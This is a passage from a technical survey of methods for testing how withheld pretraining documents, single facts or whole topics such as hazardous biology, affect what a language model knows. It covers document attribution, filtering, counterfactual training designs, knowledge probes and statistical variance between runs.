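∇L_usual = (1 − p) × ∇L_log-odds

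where L_log-odds = −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction, but the log-odds version does not vanish for a token that the model has already learned. Switching to it and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from a separate fact-tracing dataset and retrained. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's usual scores and by 40% with the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, switching to log-odds and averaging over top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%. These results are averages over eight retraining runs per setting and measure the effect of removal directly, so they are better evidence for withholding experiments than a tail-patch score.

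Sindlinger and colleagues tested gradient methods on models they had trained from scratch. They chose facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not, and checked whether the methods could find the deleted sentences. For each fact, they ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the true statement than a false one. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the fact. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for K-FAC, one of the methods, named only one entity.

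Some of those sentences may have contributed to the model's knowledge, because the filter had also removed many sentences with only one of the names. Others are probably artefacts. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length. TrackStar performed badly without that step, so it handles long passages partly by overvaluing very short ones. These results come from a single seed and a sample of sentences from the corpus.

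Checking attribution by retraining still takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, reports that validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. For a single fact, searching for names and words is still a more reliable way to start a withheld set than using gradient scores. The scores can then help find documents the search missed, including those that support the answer without stating it.

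### Topic classifiers and word lists

To remove everything a model could learn about medicine or hazardous biology, researchers use classifier filtering, since searching for a single fact helps little. They define the topic, label some examples, train a classifier to estimate the probability that a text belongs to the topic, and delete every text that scores above a threshold. A simpler version uses a word list to mark any document that contains certain terms. O'Brien and colleagues used this approach to filter biology text.

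Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a corpus of educational web pages while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. They first labelled text using sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal state into recognisable features. They then used the labels to train a much more efficient classifier, which could process the whole corpus with a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

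In their main experiments, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, a standard way to balance precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which may not suit a withholding experiment. A filter with 85% precision and 85% recall has an F1 of 0.85, while one with 60% precision and 95% recall has an F1 of only 0.74. On the BLOOM curve, the second filter would reduce accuracy by about 13 points and the first by about 8, but the second would also delete about 58% more text. Rathi and Radford found that with enough pretraining compute, even a poor classifier could be highly effective at a lower threshold, which raises recall but lowers precision.

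Filters such as word lists and classifiers make different mistakes from searches for single facts. A word list flags an unrelated novel that uses a listed term and misses a relevant page that uses none. A classifier's results depend on how its designers defined the topic's boundary, which is especially hard to draw between neighbouring subjects such as medicine and biology. Neither is much use for removing one fact, since documents that mention Dante's birthplace may be about travel, football or wine.

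### Fragments in other documents

Any method that keeps or deletes whole documents has trouble with information that takes up a small part of a page about something else. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, for example, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about 40 gigabytes of web text. They had deliberately removed non-English pages, but the model could still translate a little French.

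Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 several pairs of English and French sentences and asked it to translate another. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which Radford and colleagues attribute partly to its strong command of English. The best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5 at the time.

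A language detector run over the corpus found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. French text also appeared inside English pages. For instance, one person quoted a French saying and translated it, and another compared "perfume" with "parfum". A filter that works on whole pages either deletes the English along with the French or leaves the French in place.

Other English corpora also contain foreign text. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) estimated how much, and tested models trained on these corpora in fifty languages. The models did surprisingly well, and their performance on a language was strongly correlated with the amount of it in their training data. The paper questions whether it is practical to train a truly monolingual model at scale.

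Single facts can survive in the same way. A co-occurrence search will find a passing mention in a long document if both names are there. BM25 gives it little weight, because one mention of a word counts only about a fifth as much in a document ten times the average length as in one of average length. Gradient scores averaged over the document have the dilution problem that Yu and colleagues found. Researchers can reduce these losses by splitting documents into short passages before searching. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removed as much medical ability and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

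## How is the comparison model trained?

Once researchers have a withheld set, they need a counterfactual model that differs from the baseline only in never having trained on those documents. But removing documents also shortens the corpus, moves the remaining documents to different points in training and changes the mix of subjects. Any of these changes can affect the score on a fact, so researchers try to prevent them or measure their effect separately.

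### Deleting documents

The simplest design is to delete the withheld set and make one pass through the rest. The new model then takes fewer training steps, as happened when Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of C4. Deletion also moves every later document to an earlier step, which can change that document's effect on the model because parameter updates usually get smaller toward the end of a run.

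Researchers can make up the lost tokens by repeating some of the remaining text, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their biology runs. This works well for small withheld sets, but after a 30% removal the model would need 1.43 passes to reach the original length, so 43% of the remaining text would appear twice. The repeated text could include supporting documents that the search missed, which would give the model more chances to learn the fact.

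### Replacing documents

Another option is to replace each withheld document with a different one. Nadkarni and colleagues took replacements from the next stretch of training data and matched them by length. More than 96% had exactly as many tokens as the document they replaced. The rest were a few tokens too long, so the researchers shifted the following text and cut off the end. The model processed all the other documents in their original order.

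Matching the number of documents would not have been enough, because documents that mention both the subject and object of a fact tend to be long. They made up 2.9% of the documents but 6.1% of the tokens in one stretch of the 1-billion-parameter model's training.

The replacement text also matters. Nadkarni and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement, random documents and documents that expressed the same kind of relation about other things, such as the capitals of other countries. The score dropped by a similar amount with both, so the drop came mainly from losing the specific pair of names rather than text about capitals in general. Replacement text probably matters more when researchers remove a whole topic. For one filtered corpus, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with science documents that their classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text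 about the same.

Replacement also makes a filter's mistakes more important. Suppose that a category of text makes up a share w of the corpus, and a filter catches a share r of it. If researchers fill the gap with text that has passed through the same filter, the category's density falls to

(1 − r) / (1 − w × r)

of its original level. For a rare topic this is close to 1 − r. For a common one it is much higher. Marosi and Antal replaced chess games in which a king came under attack, and such games supplied about 94% of their chess text. A filter that caught 90% of them would therefore still leave 66% of the original density. To bring it down to 10%, the filter would have to catch more than 99%.

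### Masking the loss

Researchers can avoid having to fill gaps in the corpus by using loss masking. The withheld tokens stay in the text, so the number and order of tokens don't change, but the training software ignores the model's errors in predicting the withheld ones.

The model still takes the masked tokens as input when it predicts later ones. If a page says that Dante was born in Florence and then discusses Florentine politics, a model could learn to associate Dante with Florence from the discussion of politics, even if the software masked the statement about his birth. Rathi and Radford also tried replacing the unwanted tokens with a special placeholder. This removes the information completely but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

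Marosi and Antal compared masking with filtering in chess. When both methods left the same share of training signal about attacked kings, filtering out whole games delayed the skill only 78–87% as much as masking did. If the masked moves had taught the models much by staying in the text, masking would have had the smaller effect. As a control, they also masked an equal share of randomly chosen moves, which did not delay the skill.

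The researchers compared models at equal ability instead of equal training length. They measured each model's loss on held-out positions unrelated to the masked skill, then compared the model with a saved state of the baseline that had the same loss. This corrects for general weakness whatever its cause, but it requires saving the baseline many times during training.

### Editing names out of the text

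Editing documents removes the link between a name and its facts while preserving most of the surrounding language. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this to a whole corpus in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, using software to find the names of people, places, organizations, products, events and so on, and replace each with a placeholder such as PERSON184. The same name kept the same placeholder within a document but could get a different one elsewhere, so a model could follow a story without connecting it to other documents about the same person. They left dates and numbers unchanged.

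They trained each model design twice, once on the original text and once on the edited text, with the same size and training settings. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. They then asked the models factual questions without supplying background text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 billion tokens of the original text answered an average of 34.1% correctly across two sets of questions, while its counterpart trained on the edited text answered 2.9% correctly.

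Some of that drop could come from the placeholders making the text less natural. As a control, Cohen and colleagues replaced random tokens at the same rate, and accuracy fell only to 28.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from removing names. The edited model also did better than the original when the answer was in a passage given with the question, so it had not simply become worse at handling language.

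Accuracy depended strongly on how many names Cohen and colleagues replaced. It was 20.9% when they replaced half of the names that the software found, and 9.0% when they replaced three quarters. The software missed an estimated 10–13% of names, according to a manual check of 50 documents. The researchers suggest that the missed names were mostly rare, which would explain why so little recall remained.

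The placeholders in the questions do not explain the 2.9% result. Cohen and colleagues normally put placeholders in the questions too, and no model could say where PERSON184 was born without further information. But they report the same 2.9% for questions that kept the real names.

Because this experiment removed nearly all names, it shows that recall depends on text that links names to facts, but not which documents supplied any particular fact. Researchers could answer that question by editing only the withheld set. Marosi and Antal's comparison at equal loss does not work here, because text without names is harder to predict. In one pair of models, the final training loss was 0.82 on the original text and 2.14 on the edited text, even though the model trained on the edited text did better on questions with supplied passages.

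### The SIFT study

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) combined several of these designs and added a control that earlier work often lacked. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code, continued its training on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on a set of 500 facts called SIFT to measure how much knowledge had carried over from English.

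To find supporting sentences, they listed short forms of names, alternative Persian spellings and every correct answer for each fact. Einstein's field of work produced ten pairs of terms to search for. They also left out very common subjects, because including Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft would have removed about 6% of all tokens from the corpus.

They then continued training on five versions of the Persian corpus. The first was the complete corpus, with 60.5 billion tokens. For the second, they deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact. For the third, they deleted every sentence that named the subject at all. For the fourth, they replaced the sentences that named the subject with neutral ones, so that the model would still encounter the name. For the fifth, the random-removal control, they deleted sentences at random but kept every sentence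 that named any subject or object from the 500 facts.

Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. The wrong answers were either similar to the right one, such as other major cities in the same country, or randomly chosen answers to other questions of the same type.

| Persian training text | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy with similar wrong answers | Accuracy with random wrong answers |
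|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete corpus | – | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences deleted | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences naming subject and object deleted | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences naming the subject deleted | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.2% |

Deleting all sentences about the subjects lowered accuracy by 14 points on questions with similar wrong answers. Deleting almost as much random text made no significant difference, so having 5 billion fewer tokens to train on does not explain the drop.

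Deleting only the sentences that named both subject and object produced less than half the full drop. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned the rest from facts spread over several sentences. If one sentence names Einstein and the next says he died in Princeton, this filter keeps both. They found further evidence in the questions that each model got wrong in English, where it had little knowledge to carry over to Persian. On these, the model trained on the complete Persian corpus scored 32.1% in Persian. Deleting sentences with both names lowered this to 30.1%, but deleting every sentence with the subject lowered it to 24.4%, almost the same as the 24.1% of the model with no Persian training.

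When the test used statements, replacing the sentences led to lower accuracy than deleting them, perhaps because the model learned a shallow association with each name from the repeated neutral sentences. But when Oji and colleagues used questions and answers instead, the model trained on replaced sentences did slightly better. The choice of replacement text can therefore change a result by several points, in a direction that depends on the test.

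The random-removal control matched the amount of deleted text but not its kind. Sentences that name well-known people and places probably contain more factual information than sentences that name none of the subjects or objects. A stricter control would delete sentences about other, similarly prominent people and places. Oji and colleagues also trained only one model for each version of the corpus, so the comparison does not show how much the scores would vary between runs.

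### Starting from scratch or from a checkpoint

Oji and colleagues deliberately started from a checkpoint, a saved state of a model partway through training, because they wanted to know what the model had carried over from English. The checkpoint already answered 55% of the questions correctly in English.

Restarting from a checkpoint removes one source of random variation, because the baseline and counterfactual models begin with identical parameters. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 500 steps and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. They restored the optimizer state (the running averages used to scale each update) and kept the original learning schedule. The runs were short enough to repeat five times for each version of the data in their main experiment.

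This design can show that documents in one stretch of training helped the model learn a fact during that stretch, but not what the model would know if it had never encountered the fact, since it may have learned part of it earlier. Nadkarni and colleagues say earlier documents may be one reason why replacing the relevant ones only partly suppressed learning. The short runs also don't show whether the difference would last until the end of pretraining, since the model might learn the fact from later documents anyway.

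Cohen and colleagues measured how much the starting point can matter. Continuing to train their ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model on text without names lowered its accuracy from 34.1% to 28.5%, while a model trained from scratch on such text reached only 2.9%. Continued training therefore produced less than a fifth of the drop seen with training from scratch.

### The cost of training runs

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, and O'Brien and colleagues report it in unusual detail. They estimate the number of arithmetic operations in one run as

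C = 8.32 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The usual estimate is 6 × P × D. Theirs is higher mainly because they saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results. Each of their GPUs, the Nvidia H100, performed about 558 trillion operations per second. One run with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. Their compute contract for all the pretraining runs in the project cost $476,000.

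The table applies the same formula to other sizes. Only the figure for the 6.9-billion-parameter run is reported. The others assume equally efficient use of the GPUs, and the largest model is hypothetical. The last column is for ten baseline and ten counterfactual models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours for one run | GPU-hours for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 572 million | 69 billion | 160 | 3,300 |
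| 1 billion | 100 billion | 410 | 8,300 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 15,632 | 313,000 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.3 million | 87 million |

Twenty runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take more than three months on O'Brien and colleagues' 128 GPUs. Finding the documents adds little compute, since building and running their most compute-intensive filter used less than 1% as much as a single training run.

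Researchers therefore tend to run fewer seeds as models get larger. In most of their experiments, Marosi and Antal used three to five seeds for each model size up to 64 million parameters and one to three at 163 and 431 million. At 7 billion parameters, they used two seeds to test returning the training signal about capitals and trained only one model to test filtering out a programming language.

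Another way to save compute is to test many facts with the same pair of models, as Oji and colleagues did with their 500. This gives a more precise average over facts, but the results for all the facts share the random variation of the same two training runs. The withheld set also grows with each added fact, which makes it harder to keep the rest of the corpus the same.

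## Which probes can detect remaining knowledge?

After training the counterfactual model, researchers use tests called probes to find out what it still knows. A probe that misses knowledge leads them to overestimate the importance of the withheld documents, while one that credits the model with knowledge it lacks leads them to underestimate it. The probes below are ordered roughly from those that demand the most of the model to those that detect the faintest traces of knowledge.

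### Free answers

The most direct probe is to ask a question and grade the reply. Exact matching, which Kandpal and colleagues used, rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Many researchers therefore use ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the reply and the reference. But Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that a reply can score well by matching parts of the reference that have nothing to do with the fact. If the reference is "Dante was born in the city of Florence", the reply "Dante was born in the city of Siena" matches seven of its eight words.

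Researchers can also use a language model to grade answers, but the scores then depend on the grading rule. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained models further on invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked whether a vessel made of the metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to say that the vessel would melt, while under lenient grading it only had to repeat the fact about the metal. Models that had learned each fact from repeated copies of one statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading, compared with 3 to 4 points higher for models that had learned from varied examples.

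Even lenient grading counts only what the model writes, so a wrong free answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

### Multiple choice

In a multiple-choice probe, the prompt lists the options, and researchers usually take the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The model only has to recognise the right answer, so this probe can detect knowledge that free-answer probes miss. However, a model without the knowledge is also more likely to answer correctly.

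In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected questions about events after the release of OLMo 2, so the models could not have trained on them. They also dropped every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly in its own words in 11 attempts. When they asked the remaining questions as multiple choice, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still got about 44% right. Those answers must have come from guessing, general knowledge, or clues in the questions and options.

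### WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio is the usual multiple-choice test for hazardous biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with similar tests for cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid spreading sensitive information, the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to it, borders on it or forms one component of it. The public set has 1,273 biology questions, according to *RippleBench* (2025).

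Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

The benchmark is useful only if its scores track knowledge of more sensitive material. While preparing it, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them as a private set. They tested models with 7 and 34 billion parameters on both sets, before and after unlearning, and accuracy on the two sets was similar each time. This is reasonable evidence of a rough match, but it rests on four comparisons, and with 122 questions each private score has a standard error of about 4 points. The study also tested unlearning rather than filtering, and scores on the two sets could differ more in a model trained on filtered data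 if the filter caught one kind of text better than the other.

Li and colleagues assembled a corpus of the biology papers behind the WMDP questions, and O'Brien and colleagues later used it to build their word list. *SHRED* (2026) found that for 92.9% of the biology questions, at least one longer word from the correct answer appeared in this corpus, but many of these matches were coincidental. It concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the WMDP corpora. A model could therefore keep part of its score even if researchers withheld every document that resembled those papers.

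Test-taking shortcuts inflate the score further. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options.

All three models chose correctly on 405 questions. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been correct on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

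The filter only partly fixes the problem, because a question stayed in the subset even if two of the three models could answer it from the options alone. It may also have removed some fair questions, since a model that knows the subject can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four.

### Cloze scoring

A cloze test does not show the model the options. Researchers place each candidate answer after the question, one at a time, and compute

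score(a) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i of a | the question and the earlier tokens of a)

where n is the number of tokens in answer a. The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by n, long answers would usually lose simply because they have more tokens. The model cannot compare the options with one another, so it has fewer shortcuts.

To make a cloze version of WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to find 197 questions that can't be answered without the list of options, such as those answered by "all of the above". They dropped these, leaving 1,076 questions. The table shows how models trained on unfiltered text scored on each version.

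| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' baseline (6.9 billion parameters) | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion) | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Scores have less room to fall on the harder versions. The baseline model scores 28 points above guessing on the full set, 18 above on the robust questions and 11 above on the cloze questions.

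Cloze scoring can miss knowledge when the right answer has awkward wording, because the score depends on how likely those exact words are. For the same reason, it can favour a common phrase that would be likely after almost any question.

The result also depends on the wrong answers, known as distractors. If a question asks where an Iranian poet died and only one option is an Iranian city, a model can choose that city because the poet's name sounds Iranian. Oji and colleagues therefore compared similar distractors, such as other Iranian cities, with random ones.

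For the model trained without any Persian sentence naming the subjects, the choice of distractors changed which facts seemed to carry over better from English to Persian. They tested it in Persian on the facts it knew in English. With similar distractors, it answered 41.5% of general facts correctly and 25.0% of facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world. With random distractors, it scored 48.7% and 55.2%. The withheld set can also affect the distractors. For example, the near-absence of Warsaw from a corpus made Prague easier to choose.

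Researchers should also measure what a model without the facts scores, instead of calculating it from the number of options, because such a model often does better than random guessing. A model that Oji and colleagues trained only on Persian text scored 32.8% in English with similar distractors, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, though some English in the Persian corpus may have contributed.

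### Truth ratio

Cloze scoring records only which answer came first. The truth ratio also records by how much the right answer won or lost. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, define it as

TR = P(right answer | question)^(1/n) ÷ average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/n)

P is the probability of the whole answer, n is its number of tokens, and the average is over the plausible wrong answers. Raising P to the power 1/n gives a typical probability per token.

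Suppose a model has to complete "Dante was born in", and the two tokens of "Florence" have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The square root of their product is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.3 for Siena, 0.1 for Pisa and 0.2 for Bologna, so the average for the wrong answers is 0.2 and the truth ratio is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If the value for Florence is only 0.15 in the counterfactual model and the wrong answers' values stay the same, the ratio drops to 0.75.

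Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as recalled if the ratio is above 1, which is a lenient cutoff. If the value for Florence were 0.25, the ratio would be 1.25, although the model would still prefer Siena. A model with no knowledge of a fact will also exceed 1 on some questions by luck. They use this cutoff to decide which facts a model retrained without an article can still infer from other text, so some of those facts may be lucky guesses.

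Some researchers invert the ratio, putting the wrong answers on top, so a high value means that the model does not favour the truth. *Opt-Out* (2024) does this, and also explains why the formula usually uses a paraphrase of the right answer. Training on a particular sentence can raise the probability of that exact wording, and the ratio would then partly measure memorised phrasing.

### The log-probability of a statement

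Researchers can also measure how probable the model finds a sentence that states the fact. This probe can detect a fact too weak to produce a correct answer, as O'Neill and colleagues found when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another. They tracked the log-probability of one statement of each fact and calculated how much of the original gain remained:

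share of gain kept = (L_end − L_before) ÷ (L_after − L_before)

L_before is the log-probability before the model trained on the fact, L_after is the value immediately afterwards, and L_end is the value after all twenty facts. If the three values were −4.0, −1.0 and −1.93, the model would have kept 69% of the gain.

That was the median result for the facts the model seemed to have forgotten. Across three runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the final model answered every question about a fact incorrectly under strict grading. In most of these, the statement was still much more probable than before training. About 69% of the wrong answers (225 of 327) contained material from facts the model had learned later, so the newer facts may have been crowding out the older ones.

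A raised probability does not prove that anyone could recover the fact, and O'Neill and colleagues say their evidence for lost access is indirect. They used only one statement per fact, and the model learned the facts in further training after pretraining. The result means that even if a counterfactual model fails every question, the withheld documents may not have been the only source of the fact.

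Ordinary words can distort this probe. Any model that has learned English can easily predict most of the words in "Dante was born in the city of Florence". *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) therefore scores only the tokens that carry the fact, such as a name. Comparing the true statement with similar false ones also helps, because a model may give a higher probability to any sentence about Dante's birthplace, true or false.

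### Loss on domain text

Researchers can test for knowledge of a whole topic without writing questions by measuring the model's average loss on documents about that topic. This probe can detect knowledge that a set of questions would miss, but it also reflects vocabulary, style and general language ability. For example, a model can predict medical prose better because it has learned how medical papers are written, without knowing more medicine.

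Averaging can also hide knowledge of a single fact. Suppose five tokens of a 1,000-token page state the fact, and knowing it lowers the loss on each of those tokens from 6 to 1. The average loss on the page falls by only 0.025. Loss on domain text is therefore better for measuring the effect of removing a topic than of removing a fact.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained such probes on invented biographies. Li and colleagues trained probes for every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, to check whether an unlearned model still had knowledge that its answers didn't show.

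Several studies have found more knowledge in hidden states than in models' answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of ranking candidate answers in three models. The method that used internal information measured 40% more knowledge, on average, than any method that used only the models' outputs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the model's own choice, and found that the hidden states contained both, even when the two disagreed.

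Ye and colleagues report a similar gap for rare facts in OLMo 2, with a probe score of 84% compared with 54% for the models' answers. The first figure measures how well a classifier separates cases and the second how often a model answers correctly, so the 30-point difference does not measure the amount of hidden knowledge.

Probes can also indicate knowledge that a model does not have. Ye and colleagues' linear probes scored between 71% and 85% on facts from the training corpus, depending on the model, the subject and the prompt. On events after the models' release, they scored between 49% and 70%. A probe trained on right answers can learn patterns in the questions, possibly including that the right option tends to be the longest. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on a model that cannot know the facts.

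### How well do the probes separate known cases?

Researchers can test a probe on models whose training they control. Dorna and colleagues used one 1-billion-parameter Llama model to build 30 models trained on facts about fictional authors and 30 not trained on them. A probe's separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher on the probe than a randomly chosen model from the second. A score of 0.5 means the probe cannot tell the two groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test.

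| Probe | Separation, Dorna and colleagues | Separation, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Test based on the loss | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Word overlap of free answers (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Probability, paraphrased version | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In both studies, the truth ratio detected remaining knowledge much better than free answers or the answer's plain probability, probably because dividing by the probability of wrong answers cancels out much of the general difference between models. Lee and colleagues also tested measures based on hidden layers, which scored from 0.65 to 0.97, so looking inside a model is not necessarily more reliable.

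These rankings may not apply fully to pretraining, because the models learned the facts through brief fine-tuning on invented material. The rankings can also change with the kind of model. In a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) found a truth-ratio separation of only 0.81, and cloze and classification tests did relatively poorly.

### Worked examples, paraphrases and control questions

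A model that has only had pretraining may respond to a question with another question. Researchers therefore often put a few worked examples before the real question to show the format without further training, as Kandpal and colleagues did. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 examples from questions they had set aside to try to draw out knowledge that a plain prompt had missed.

Examples can raise a model's score without revealing hidden knowledge. When Ye and colleagues added five examples, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose by 3.5 and 6.0 points on two sets of facts from its training corpus, and by 1.8 and 3.7 points on two sets of questions about events after its release. The model could not have learned about those events in training, so some of its gain must have come from learning how to take the test. The larger models gained almost nothing on either kind of question.

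A counterfactual model could also appear to lack knowledge because it is unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format, particularly if the filter removed many exam-style documents. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training their baseline and one filtered model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Scores on the robust questions rose by about 2 points for both, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

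Researchers should also ask each question in several ways. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple rewording raised the scores of unlearned models as much as tenfold. Oji and colleagues averaged over five sentence templates per relation, and accuracy for the same model differed by up to 5.2 points between templates. O'Neill and colleagues used five question types, from plain recall to reasoning questions like the one about the vessel. Paraphrases should supplement the original wording rather than replace it, because the paraphrased version of the probability probe did worse than the original in the separation tests.

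Control questions cover knowledge that the experiment should leave intact. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU, a general exam with 57 subjects. They scored high-school and college biology, which are close to the filtered material, separately from 53 more distant subjects. Close controls can reveal damage that distant ones do not. For example, an unlearning method that Li and colleagues tested preserved most of a model's knowledge of college biology but removed its knowledge of introductory virology.

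*RippleBench* contains 352,961 questions at increasing distances from the WMDP-Bio topics. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance for some unlearning methods but stayed low at every distance for others. In a withholding experiment, a drop in accuracy that fades with distance would suggest that the missing documents caused it, while a similar drop at every distance would suggest a weaker model.

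### Which probes support which conclusion?

To show that the withheld documents helped a model answer a question, researchers need to see scores drop on a probe that the baseline passes comfortably, while control scores stay stable. Cloze scoring with similar distractors and several wordings is a good choice for single facts. For hazardous biology, the 868 robust questions leave more room for a drop than the cloze questions do, but a model can more easily pass them without the knowledge.

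To show that a fact survived, a probe must be hard to pass by luck. A correct free-form answer is strong evidence if it is specific and hard to guess. A cloze score or truth ratio is convincing only if it clearly exceeds that of a model that never had access to the fact. A good multiple-choice result or a successful linear probe is not enough, because shortcuts can produce either.

Claims that a fact is gone depend on the most sensitive probes. The truth ratio, the log-probability of the fact compared with false alternatives, and linear-probe accuracy should all fall to the level of a model trained without the fact. Researchers also need a relearning test to rule out knowledge that returns after a little more training.

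A single benchmark score can mislead in either direction about whether knowledge of a whole topic remains. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored close to guessing on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio but about 34% on the robust multiple-choice version. The cloze score alone would suggest that no knowledge remained, while the multiple-choice score could reflect either residual knowledge or shortcuts still present in the robust version.

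## How much of a difference between two runs is chance?

Two models almost never get the same score on a probe, even if they trained on the same documents. Before researchers attribute a drop to the withheld documents, they need to know how large a drop could occur with nothing withheld. The score varies by chance with the choice of questions, the random seed, and the hardware, which can give slightly different results each time it runs the same calculation.

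### The choice of questions

A test contains only a sample of the questions that researchers could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n of them (the typical distance between the score and p) is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

Kandpal and colleagues' retraining test had 100 questions in each bin. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 7 points about a third of the time, and more than 14 points about one time in twenty.

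This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. When they answer the same ones, a question that is hard for both adds nothing to the gap. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. If b is the share that only the baseline model gets right and c is the share that only the counterfactual model gets right, the drop is b − c, and

SE(drop) = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

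Suppose the baseline model gets 50 of 100 questions right and the counterfactual model gets 40. If the baseline alone is right on 15 questions and the counterfactual model alone is right on 5, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, and the 10-point drop is just large enough to pass the usual 5% significance test. If those counts are 25 and 15, the standard error is 6.2 points and the result is inconclusive. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so readers can run this paired test only if researchers publish each model's answer to every question.

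### The seed

A paired test can show that two particular models differ, but not that their corpora caused the difference, because models trained on the same corpus with different seeds also differ. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished between a single trained model and the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT, an earlier language model, 25 times so that researchers could study the procedure.

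In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment at a larger scale. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial weights. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores across seeds, which is the typical distance of one run from the average. The last column is calculated from the average accuracy using the formula above.

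| Benchmark | Questions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
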